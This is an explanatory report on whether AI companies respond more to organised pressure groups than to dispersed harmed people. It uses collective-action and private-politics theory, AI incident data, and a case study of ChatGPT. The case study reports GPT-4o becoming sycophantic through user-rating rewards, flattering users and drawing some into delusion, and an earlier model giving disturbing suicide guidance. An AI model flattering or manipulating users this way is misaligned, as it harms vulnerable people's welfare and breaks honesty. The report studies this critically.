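# Which publics AI developers respond to on safety: organised pressure and dispersed affected groups

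## What are mobilised publics, diffuse groups and company responses?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) receive complaints about safety from paying users, parents, campaign groups, journalists, governments and their own staff. Sometimes the company changes a product or policy, sometimes it issues a statement, and sometimes it does nothing. These companies range from small app makers to frontier developers, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models. This report asks whom they respond to, and in particular whether a small organised group gets more of a response than a much larger group that bears the harm but has nobody to act for it. "The public", "pressure" and "response" can each mean several things, so this section defines them first.

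### Publics and proxies

In *The public and its problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey defined a public by the consequences of what people do. A dealing between two people is private if it affects only them. If it also affects others, seriously enough that somebody ought to look after the effects systematically, those others form a public. For example, asking a chatbot to tidy up a cover letter is a private dealing between the user and the company behind it. But when someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate, it affects a person who never agreed to be involved. Once thousands of people do the same, the potential victims form a public, though most of them have never met.

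People belong to a public in this sense because of what happens to them, whether or not they do anything about it. Whether they act matters a great deal when studying AI companies, so the two cases need separate terms. A mobilised public is a group of people who act together on a company through a campaign, organisation, petition, strike, boycott or coordinated lawsuit. A diffuse affected group is made up of people who share a harm or risk but are scattered, with no organisation acting for them. Dewey thought the public of his day was too large and scattered to recognise itself. With AI, some members may not even know that they belong. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening program usually learns only that the employer chose someone else.

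Dewey also saw that people outside a dealing need others to represent them in it. He had public officials in mind, but a wider range of proxies deals with AI companies. A proxy is any regulator, court, journalist, auditor or advocacy group that presses the claims of people who have not organised themselves. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how much proxies do. It recorded who did what after 1,060 incidents listed in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI harms. Somebody investigated in 357 of them. Government bodies led 220 of the investigations and media organisations 77, while affected users hardly ever led one. In the 114 incidents where somebody imposed a penalty, it was nearly always a government body. A language model did most of the coding. When checked against human coders, it was right about the action 87% of the time and about the actor 79% of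 the time. The counts are therefore approximate, but errors of that size would not overturn the wide gap between proxies and affected users.

A proxy has its own interests. Editors pick stories that readers will follow, and advocacy groups pick cases they think they can win, so a company can satisfy a proxy with a response that the people it stands in for did not want. Xiao and colleagues found that the people harmed seldom had a say in whether a company paid compensation, in what form, or to whom.

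One person can also belong to several publics at once. A woman might pay for a chatbot at work, have a fourteen-year-old who talks to a companion app at night, and vote. As a user, she may want a model that refuses fewer requests, but as a parent she may want one that refuses more. As a citizen, she may care most about whether anybody outside the company tests it. The company sees her mainly as a subscriber, through user metrics, which are aggregate records of ratings, return visits and cancellations. These records don't show what she thinks as a parent or a voter.

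### Number, severity and organisation

A harm's reach, its severity for each person, and how well the affected people are organised vary independently, though they are easy to confuse. There are examples of every combination in AI.

| People reached | Harm to each | Organised? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Severe | Yes | Hollywood writers and actors who feared for their livelihoods and struck in 2023, partly over studios' use of AI |
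| Many | Severe | No | Pupils in South Korean schools who appeared in deepfake pornography |
| Many | Milder | Yes | Opponents of Proctorio, software that watches students during exams, at the University of British Columbia |
| Many | Milder | No | Users of the photo app FaceApp, whose "hot" filter favoured European features |
| Few | Severe | Yes | Bereaved families who sue a chatbot company together |
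| Few | Severe | No | People who sued Tesla over a crash involving its autonomous driving system |
| Few | Milder | Yes | Several religious authors who sued Meta and Microsoft over the use of their books |
| Few | Milder | No | The Air Canada customer whom the airline's chatbot misinformed |

Six of these rows come from incidents that Xiao and colleagues describe; the strike and the bereaved families do not. The placings are rough, and Xiao and colleagues did not grade incidents by number or severity. The count also depends on who is included. Several authors signed that lawsuit, but counting every writer whose books a company may have used would move the row up to "many".

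Unless the properties are kept apart, a comparison can credit one with the effect of another. Suppose one company changes its chatbot after a few bereaved families sue, and another ignores complaints from a million users about a tasteless filter. The families were organised, but they had also suffered far more, and either fact could explain the difference. A fairer test compares groups of similar size with similar harms. FaceApp's users and Proctorio's opponents come fairly close, and comparing them does not suggest that organisation helps. FaceApp withdrew its filter after criticism that was mostly scattered posts online. The campaign against Proctorio, which the advocacy group Fight for the Future launched, spread resistance to exam surveillance among students and other groups, but Xiao and colleagues record no change by the company. Two cases prove very little, but they do point to a fourth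 variable, which is how much of its business a company would give up by conceding. Proctorio had more to lose than FaceApp because it sells the surveillance its opponents objected to, while FaceApp had many other filters.

Large groups are also hard to organise because of the free-rider problem. Each member gains from a successful campaign whether or not they contribute, so too few contribute. Xiao and colleagues add that people struggle to act together when each suffers the harm alone or when the harm's legal status is unclear. They found public outcry in only 95 of the 1,060 incidents. Members of the general public took part in 70 of those 95, and affected users in 28.

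### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman named the two ways people can respond when a company or organisation lets them down. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, defines exit as withdrawing from the relationship, for example by cancelling a subscription, and voice as trying to improve it through communication, for example by writing to the company, signing a petition or complaining in public. A customer can do both by cancelling and explaining why in an angry post.

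Exit shows up quickly in user metrics, but managers have to guess why subscriptions fell. Voice gives them the reason, though it takes time and courage, and managers can ignore it. Easy exit can also reduce voice. Hirschman's example was a declining state school whose most demanding parents move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have said what was wrong with it. Something similar may happen with chatbots, since a user who can switch to a competitor in two minutes has little reason to spend a month campaigning.

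All of this assumes that the dissatisfied person is a customer, but many people whom AI products harm are not. A pupil shown in a deepfake image has no account to cancel with the company whose software made it. The company's user metrics don't record the harm to her, but they may count the person who made the image as a satisfied customer. Other people use a product because somebody else chose it. A student whose university requires Proctorio is formally a user, but can avoid the software only by dropping the course.

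These people still have voice in principle. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to Hirschman's book, points out that some people have neither exit nor voice, and treats this as a sign of oppression. People held at the Rikers Island jail in New York came close to this, because they could not leave and had little means of making themselves heard. The consultancy McKinsey supplied an analytics system to the jail, which kept using it after the news organisation ProPublica published a critical investigation.

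Political scientists disagree about how much influence people have by complaining ("voice") when they cannot leave ("exit"). One view is that a complaint carries weight only if the person making it could leave and the organisation would miss them, which would make non-users nearly powerless against an AI company. The other is that being trapped gives people a reason to organise. If a government multiplies the price of water, nobody can go without it, so people who would otherwise have looked after themselves protest together in the streets. The answer depends mainly on whether trapped people can find each other. People who pay the same water bill live in the same city and know who sent it, but people whose faces appear in deepfakes may live in different places and have been harmed by different culprits.

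The figures from Xiao and colleagues partly fit the gloomier view. Affected users joined a public outcry in 2.6% of incidents and started legal action in 7.9%. For affected non-users the shares were 0.6% and 2.6%, and they appeared in no other kind of action. But the researchers did not report how many incidents harmed non-users, so the lower shares may be partly because fewer incidents harmed them.

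### A scale of responses

A company's reply to a complaint can take five forms, in rising order of commitment:

1. Silence: the company says nothing in public.
2. Acknowledgement: it recognises the complaint, in a statement or a meeting.
3. Pledge: it promises a change. Air Canada, for instance, said it would update its chatbot.
4. Product change: it alters, restricts or withdraws a product, or changes a decision about releasing one. LinkedIn revised an algorithm that predicted names in order to reduce its gender bias.
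5. Binding rule: a law, court order or enforceable agreement holds the company to the change.

Acknowledgements and pledges are symbolic responses because they do not change the product or the company's decisions. A product change or a binding rule is a substantive response, but only if outsiders can check it. For example, the chief executive of the design company Figma ordered an internal review of an AI feature that appeared to copy existing designs, but the review does not qualify because the company never fully disclosed the findings. A concession is any change in a company's conduct in the direction a group asked for, whatever its cause.

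Symbolic responses are far more common. Xiao and colleagues found a public statement from the party responsible in 541 of the 1,060 incidents. A system's design was changed in 112, content or a product was removed in 121, and a product or feature was permanently withdrawn in 47. A new law or policy followed in 79, but some of those were companies' internal policies, which bind no one else. The statements are a weaker sign of responsiveness than their number suggests, because they include denials. Tesla, for example, responded to the crash lawsuit by publishing vehicle logs that pointed to driver error. The absence of a statement is also hard to interpret, because the repository relies mostly on news reports, which miss private letters and unannounced repairs. Counting unannounced repairs would narrow the gap between the number of statements and the number of changes, but such repairs would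 have to be very common to close it.

Compensation, which appeared in 65 incidents, is not on the scale. It pays for past harm but may leave the product unchanged. A binding rule also does not always achieve more than a voluntary product change. New York City requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and publish audit results, but that law does not require them to correct bias found in an audit.

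How long a change lasts also helps to tell a large response from a small one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, and its case against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal ended in a 20-year order. Both restrictions have a known length, and the FTC can enforce them. A company that withdraws a feature voluntarily need not explain the decision or stick to it, and Xiao and colleagues note that similar functions sometimes return in a modified form.

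The other measure is whom the change covers. TikTok added a Dutch version of its privacy policy after users complained, which helped people who read Dutch. South Korea banned possessing and viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes, and Taiwan made it a crime to create or distribute deepfakes, but neither law directly helped victims in countries without such a law. A substantive, permanent change can therefore still miss most of the people with the same complaint.

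### Cause and safety

When a company changes course after a protest, the protest is an obvious explanation, but often nobody has tested it. The company may have already planned the change. A regulator may have been pressing for the change in private, or a shocking news story may have prompted both the protest and the change. Sensible campaigners also target companies that look ready to give way, which makes campaigns seem more powerful than they are.

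South Korea's deepfake law shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of public outcry. The journalist Ko Narin exposed the images, the public reacted, the government investigated the messaging service Telegram, and the new law followed. This order of events does not show whether legislators would have acted on her reporting alone or needed the outcry. Xiao and colleagues recorded which actions followed each incident but did not test what caused them, so their counts cannot show whether outcry works.

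Conceding to a campaign does not necessarily make anyone safer, because some campaigns ask for less protection. ChatGPT users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, a model that critics had faulted for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of truth or their welfare. A company that grants such a request is responsive but may leave some of its users worse off. A company can also add a safeguard that no group demanded and many customers dislike. Whether a change makes people safer depends on how the product then affects them, and the size of the campaign is poor evidence of that effect.

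## Why might a company answer a small organised group before a large dispersed one?

Two bodies of theory explain why a company may not first answer the complaint that affects the most people or involves the most harm, even though doing so might be fairer. The economist Mancur Olson explained why most members of a large group never complain. Later work on private politics, meaning attempts to change a company's conduct by pressing it directly instead of through legislation, explains which complaints a company can't safely ignore.

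### Why large groups stay silent

People who share an interest do not necessarily act together on it. Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), against the usual assumption among economists, and summarised it in *collective action* (2008), an economics dictionary entry. The free-rider problem is worst in a large group, where one person's money or time almost never decides whether a campaign succeeds. Self-interested members therefore don't contribute.

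Suppose a chatbot company overcharges a million customers by $20 each, and its chatbot gives 200 small firms bad tax advice that costs them $50,000 each. The customers lose $20m in total and the firms lose $10m. Organising costs $50 per customer, because the customers have to find and persuade each other, and $2,000 per firm, because the firms need lawyers. Even if both groups recovered all their losses, each customer would end up $30 worse off for having organised, while each firm would end up $48,000 better off. The company therefore hears from the firms, although their total loss is half as large.

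These customers are right to stay silent, because their campaign would cost $50m and recover only $20m. But Olson's argument also applies to groups that would gain from organising. If the campaign cost each customer only $5, it would cost $5m in total and still recover $20m. Each customer would still do better by keeping the $5 and letting the other 999,999 pay.

The firms are also tempted not to contribute. If one firm's $2,000 buys a 200th of the chance of success, it is worth only $250 to that firm. But nine firms could fund the whole $400,000 campaign and recover $450,000 between them. Nine firms can meet in one room, and each can refuse to sign unless the others do. Even at $5 a head, more than 250,000 customers would have to reach the same agreement.

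Olson described two ways a group can overcome the free-rider problem, and one is to be small. Being small helps most when one member has far more at stake than the rest. A firm that had lost $1m would pay for the whole campaign itself, and the other 199 members would benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

The other way to get people to contribute is a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributed. Some trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations in several countries deduct dues from the rebates farmers get from cooperatives, and professional associations offer members journals, certification and referrals. Even with these incentives, organising a large group usually takes a long time and needs skilled leaders.

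People who are already well placed find selective incentives easier to arrange. Doctors usually organise before labourers do, and Olson found no country where the unemployed had organised. They have no workplace to meet in, and nobody can make membership a condition of being unemployed. Applicants whom a screening program rejects are in much the same position, while the engineers who built the program may sit in one office.

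The internet has made some kinds of participation almost effortless. A person can sign a petition in less than a minute, so people are less tempted to leave it to others. But managers know how little effort signing takes, and may not see a signature as a sign that the person would cancel a subscription or go to court.

### What the company stands to lose

The economist David Baron coined the term "private politics". In *Private Politics* (Baron 2003), "private" means not relying on lawmaking or the courts, and "politics" means people trying to further their interests by imposing their will on others. A boycott fits this definition. A coordinated lawsuit is also organised pressure, but it falls outside the definition because it relies on the courts.

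Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, built a mathematical model of such a campaign. Activists make a demand, offer a reward if the company agrees and threaten harm if it refuses. The company concedes only if

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

Here π(x_0) is the company's profit if it carries on as before, π(x_D) is its profit if it meets the demand, r is the value of the reward and h is the cost of the threatened harm. For the company to comply, the reward and the avoided harm must together be worth at least the profit it gives up. Threats can fail, for example because the activists cannot raise the money, so Baron and Diermeier multiply both the reward and the harm by the probability that the activists can deliver them.

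Suppose that a safeguard would cost a company $5m and that activists offer no reward for adding it. If refusing carries a 30% chance of a campaign that costs $30m in lost business, the expected loss is $9m, so the company should concede, as it should at any probability above about 17%. Now suppose that nobody affected has organised, but that a regulator has a 10% chance of winning a $100m fine on their behalf. The expected loss is $10m, so the company again has reason to add the safeguard. In both cases, the company should count only the losses that the safeguard would prevent, which excludes any fine it will receive anyway for last year's conduct.

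The number of people harmed is not a term in the inequality, so it matters only if it makes the threat bigger or more likely. This can happen without any organisation. If 3% of a million subscribers who each pay $240 a year cancel, the company loses $7.2m a year, which is more than the safeguard costs. People who have never subscribed cannot put pressure on the company this way, however many of them are harmed.

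People who don't buy from a company may still be able to put pressure on it through its business partners. The Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests. Few members of the public bought directly from Boise Cascade, so the network targeted shops that sold its products. Home Depot agreed to phase out old-growth timber, and its competitor Lowe's gave in before the network had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade agreed to stop when it faced losing part of its market. People harmed by an image generator could similarly put pressure on the app stores that distribute it.

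Activists can also make conceding more attractive. Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten harm, from cooperative ones, who offer a company their expertise. Baron's *Going Head to Head* (2003) describes how McDonald's dealt with both. By 1990 the company had agreed under pressure to replace its polystyrene sandwich boxes. The advocacy group Environmental Defense then invited it to talks, and their joint task force found 40 steps that would cut the company's solid waste by 80%. In the model, such help lowers the cost of conceding, so a smaller threat is enough.

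Baron and Diermeier also work out which campaigns activists will choose. In one version of their model, activists' costs rise with the square of the harm they inflict, so the harm they threaten is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the company is willing to yield at all. A company with an 80% chance of being willing faces four times the threatened harm of one with a 50% chance. If each unit of change costs the company twice as much, activists ask for a quarter as much change. Activists should therefore win mostly against companies that were ready to yield, and should win only small changes where change is expensive.

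Some companies refuse an organised group's demands. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened to boycott the brewer Anheuser-Busch unless it gave 15% of its bank deposits, wholesale contracts and purchasing to black-owned businesses. The company already had a good record on minority employment and strong ties with black leaders in its home city. It publicised that record, and Jackson eventually backed down without an agreement. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, but he does not conclude that they are unimportant, because many companies change their policies early to avoid becoming a target. Those changes never appear in a count of boycotts. The sociologist Brayden King has since studied which boycotted companies concede.

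Managers also have to notice a group before they can estimate the harm it could do the company. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, proposed that managers' attention to a group depends on its power to make the company do something, the legitimacy of its claim, or how proper the claim seems, and the claim's urgency, or how quickly it needs an answer. Parents whose child has come to harm have a legitimate and urgent claim, but may have little power until a lawyer or a senator takes up their case. A large corporate customer has power even when it wants nothing in particular. Rejected job applicants may have a legitimate claim that nobody sees as urgent, because the applicants don't know what happened to them.

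The cost model leaves out legitimacy, which may explain why executives meet some groups that could do them little damage. But executives can give a group attention without conceding anything, and a group with legitimacy but no power might get a symbolic response more often than a substantive one.

### Do weak interests win anyway?

Consumers in France and Germany gained many legal protections in the 1970s. Olson's argument alone would predict very few, because consumers are numerous and scattered, and each has little at stake in any one purchase. In *The Contested Consumer* (Trumbull, 2004), a draft book on the two countries, the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull reports that Germany had passed 25 consumer laws between the Second World War and 1970, and 338 by 1978. France went from 37 laws and ministerial decrees to 94 over the same eight years. Courts in both countries also made it easier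 for people to win damages for defective products. These changes began as governments were starting to loosen their control of other markets, and industry opposed most of the early measures.

Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, built a general theory on cases from several countries and industries, including credit, medicines and farming. He argues that a diffuse group's main difficulty is appearing legitimate, and that organising is secondary. Activists, regulators and some companies form what he calls a "legitimacy coalition" around a story about the public good, such as protecting people from harm or giving more of them access to a product. An industry that opposes such a coalition looks selfish, and its money and lobbyists help it less than Olson's theory would suggest. Trumbull uses this to explain why drug companies in America and farming interests in Europe have had less influence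 on policy than many people assume.

This seriously challenges the idea that only organised groups count. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) reports that the American writer Jonathan Rauch, after reading the book, considered whether Olson had been wrong or history had overtaken him. A review of the book in *Political Science Quarterly* calls its central point "clearly correct", but objects that Olson never said large groups could not form. He said they need something beyond a shared interest, such as selective incentives, ideology or social ties.

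Trumbull's earlier figures support that defence of Olson. Between 1970 and 1980, French state funding for consumer groups rose from 3.7m francs to nearly 40m, and German funding rose from DM12m to DM48m. Because taxes are compulsory, state funding solved the consumers' free-rider problem. Organisation also affected which side the rules favoured. French consumer groups mobilised their members against a poorly organised industry and won rules that put more of the risk on producers. German consumer groups were weaker, and the well-organised producers they faced got rules closer to what they wanted. Germany's higher count of laws does not contradict this, since the two countries' totals cover different kinds of measure and do not show how strict each one was.

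All of this evidence concerns public policy, and companies make decisions differently. A legislator needs votes, and a million people with a $20 grievance have a million votes whether or not they organise. People who don't buy a company's product provide none of the revenue it needs. Legislators also usually have to defend a law in public, where a selfish argument can lose, while a company can turn down a request without giving a reason.

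Dispersed groups also have fewer allies inside a company than in government. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues studied lobbying in Washington. About 40% of the advocates in their study were government officials and about a quarter were citizens' groups, according to a Cato Institute review of their book. So in Washington, someone may already be paid to argue for people who never organised. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is probably its safety staff, who may raise harms to people who are not customers. But their managers can overrule them, and outsiders may never learn that they tried.

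Legitimacy can still affect a company indirectly, by making a proxy more likely to act. The company that would have to spend $5m on a safeguard does better to refuse if a regulator has only a 2% chance of winning the $100m fine, because the expected loss is $2m. Public sympathy for the victims may persuade the regulator to put more lawyers on the case. If that raises the chance to 10%, the expected loss becomes $10m and the company does better to add the safeguard.

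A company that has conceded may join the coalition, because it now bears costs that its competitors don't and gains if they have to follow. When Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over loans for environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive offered to telephone the network's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same. An AI company that has paid for a safeguard has a similar reason to support a law that requires one.

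Trumbull's theory therefore applies best to company decisions where a regulator, court or journalist can act on public sympathy. Otherwise, companies will probably make only easy changes in response to sympathy alone, such as FaceApp's withdrawal of its "hot" filter.

### Five explanations and what they predict

A company's concession can have several possible explanations. In 1995 the oil company Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, at sea. Greenpeace activists occupied the platform on 30 April and organised a boycott of Shell. On 22 May the workers' representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board objected to the plan. In June, sales at German Shell stations fell by 20 to 30%. On 19 June the German economics minister announced that his ministry would join the boycott, and Shell abandoned the plan the next day. Activists, insiders, customers and the state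 had all put pressure on Shell within eight weeks, so we cannot tell from the order of events which of them it was answering.

The severity of the harm does not explain Shell's decision well. Soon afterwards, an article in *Nature* judged that sinking the platform would probably have had a minimal effect on the environment. Greenpeace had estimated that the platform held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, while Shell put the figure at about 100. Greenpeace later apologised for its error. A concession like this may do little good. In a model of corporate campaigns by Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, the typical campaign that benefits society concerns a serious harm and targets a company that cares intensely about its reputation.

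Each of the five explanations predicts something different about AI companies.

| Explanation | When the company changes | Who benefits | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised pressure | After a campaign begins or escalates | Groups that organise, even if others suffer as much | Unorganised groups with similar harms get the same change just as soon |
| State pressure | Before a deadline, hearing or likely penalty | People in places where a regulator or court can act, organised or not | The company makes the same change where no authority can reach it |
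| User metrics | After ratings, use or subscriptions fall | Users whom the company fears losing | The company keeps a safeguard that drives users away |
| Insider leverage | After staff or investors object or threaten to leave | Whoever those insiders care about, including non-users | The company ignores insiders it can't easily replace |
| Severity weighed against the cost of a fix | When it learns of a serious harm that it can fix affordably | The people worst affected, whoever complains | A severe harm with a cheap fix continues until somebody applies pressure |

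Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A company may change its product everywhere because running two versions is expensive, even if it was worried about only one country's regulator. Competitors that no campaign has named may also change their products because they expect to be targeted next.

Organised pressure and state pressure are particularly hard to separate because each can work through the other. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2013) model a boycott as a waiting game that costs both sides money and in which each hopes the other gives up first. If there is no regulator, the company changes its conduct to avoid or end the boycott. If there is a regulator, the company changes to prevent a rule that would cost it more than a voluntary change. Activists then boycott mainly because a rule is more likely while a boycott is under way, and boycotts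 tend to be shorter and to fail more often. The same protest and concession can therefore have different causes, depending on whether a regulator could have stepped in.

Two of the paper's examples show how much activist pressure and government pressure can differ. Activists repeatedly boycotted Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula, and the company made small concessions, then reversed them. In India, the marketing effectively ended only when the government banned it in 2003. In San Francisco, the city didn't wait for a campaign before it stopped restaurants from giving away toys with unhealthy children's meals in 2010. McDonald's complied by charging ten cents for the toy.

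When a campaign persuades people to cancel their subscriptions, a company could be responding to the campaign or to its user metrics, and its later behaviour should show which. A company that follows its metrics will respond to a fall in subscriptions whether or not anybody organised it, and may weaken a safeguard once it sees that people use the product less. If the company fears the campaign, it has reason to keep the safeguard while the campaigners are watching.

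Olson's argument and the cost model both imply that an AI company's staff have leverage over it. They are few compared with its users, and they already know each other. If the company would struggle to replace them, even a few resignations could harm it more than a large petition. But staff may not share the priorities of the people harmed, and they have less influence when the company can hire easily.

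Severity is hard to separate from organisation because people with large losses have more reason to organise. Suppose the chatbot company could spend $5m to put right either the overcharging or the bad tax advice. A manager who cared only about total losses would help the million customers first, because they had lost $20m. A manager who cared most about the damage to each victim would start with the 200 firms, which had lost $50,000 each, and so would a manager who simply gave in to pressure.

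## How do ChatGPT's users make themselves heard, and what changes when they do?

By late 2025 about 800 million people a week used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Nearly all of them influence it through user metrics, often without realising it, and far fewer do so through complaints and campaigns. Both channels affected GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for more than a year until August 2025. Ratings helped produce a version so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later removed the model itself, restored it after users protested, and then retired it during an even more active protest.

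### How ratings produced a flattering model

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who runs the product, recalls that this was controversial because the company's researchers cared whether a demonstration impressed people and saw little reason to count its users. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. This history comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

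OpenAI also used users' ratings in training, as its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. In one stage, the model writes replies to prompts, and OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The result depends on how much each signal counts towards the total score.

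The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

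An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 5.8. If it makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6.5. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company chose flattery as a goal.

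OpenAI built many candidate versions and gave the best few to a small share of users in A/B tests, which compare how different groups respond to different versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The staff who tried HH by hand were less keen. A member of Model Behavior, the OpenAI team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's own account is milder. It admits that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but maintains that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on tests and worried more about tone and style.

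The disagreement matters because overruling a specific warning is worse than overruling a vague one. The employees who described the Slack channel were recalling events after the update had become an embarrassment, while OpenAI had an interest in appearing not to have known. In both accounts, the company chose the A/B results over the testers' warnings. It had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to compare with those results. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

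In theory the testers had leverage as employees, and they were experts on the question at issue. But neither account mentions anyone threatening to resign or to delay the launch, and without a threat or a measurement, they had only their opinion to offer. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

### Who got the update withdrawn?

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Users immediately began complaining that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

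These complainants had no organisation and did not need one to get a response. OpenAI attributes its decision to two days of monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", which could mean ratings, public complaints or both. The ratings in the A/B test had been good, so the company probably learned something from the complaints that its metrics had not shown. Reversing course was also easy, since an earlier version was ready to use. The episode resembles FaceApp's withdrawal of its "hot" filter in both respects.

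The remedy suited the people who had complained better than the people most at risk. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding. Users who had found HH ridiculous got a less irritating chatbot within five days, but those drawn in by the flattery kept a milder form of it until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August.

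Some of the people at risk had already written to OpenAI. In March, Altman and other executives received several odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The writers were delighted, so their emails were only partly voice in Hirschman's sense, and the company had to work out for itself that their delight might be a sign of a problem.

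OpenAI also promised to change how it approves updates. It said it would treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good, test for sycophancy, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates. Outsiders can check whether the company announces an update, but they can't easily check whether testers' doubts now stop one, so most of this counts as a pledge.

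### Why ratings miss harm

A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one reply, so it cannot capture harm that comes later. If ChatGPT tells someone that a bad business plan is brilliant, they may rate the reply highly and lose money on the plan six months later.

Return visits can mislead in a different way, because the people doing worst may visit most. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that measures success by return visits would count these heavy users among its most satisfied.

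Averages also hide rare harms. In a hypothetical A/B test with 100,000 users, a new version seriously harms 100 and leads 1,000 others to come back more often. Even if all 100 stopped using ChatGPT at once, the number of returning users would still rise by 900, and a manager who saw only the total would release the new version.

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and material that exploited children. The company could also have searched conversations for signs of distress, but it was not yet doing so. The *New York Times* later found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. The reporters acted as a proxy for people who had no way of finding each other. Their count shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are or how many of these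 people would have fallen ill anyway.

OpenAI's staff already knew about the risk. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, ran on an earlier OpenAI model, and many of its customers fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her worry, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the *New York Times* that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If she is right, OpenAI's delay in measuring that harm was probably not due to ignorance.

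### How many users were in distress?

OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. The last column below applies them to 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
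| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved, and that a detector for something so rare will raise false alarms. Suppose that 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 500 wrongly.

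The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anybody's distress, since many people who were already suicidal will have turned to it for help. But the estimates leave out vulnerable people who had not yet shown clear signs. Mental health professionals told the *New York Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because by some estimates 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

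Along with the estimates, OpenAI announced changes it had made with the help of more than 170 clinicians. It had retrained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, calm conversations and point people towards professional care. It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Future models would have to pass tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide.

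OpenAI estimated that the retrained model fell short of the company's standards 65 to 80% less often than the version released in August. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer bad ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the conversations, and pairs of clinicians agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. But outsiders also found improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found it much better in simulated crises. The change counts as a substantive response because outsiders could test it.

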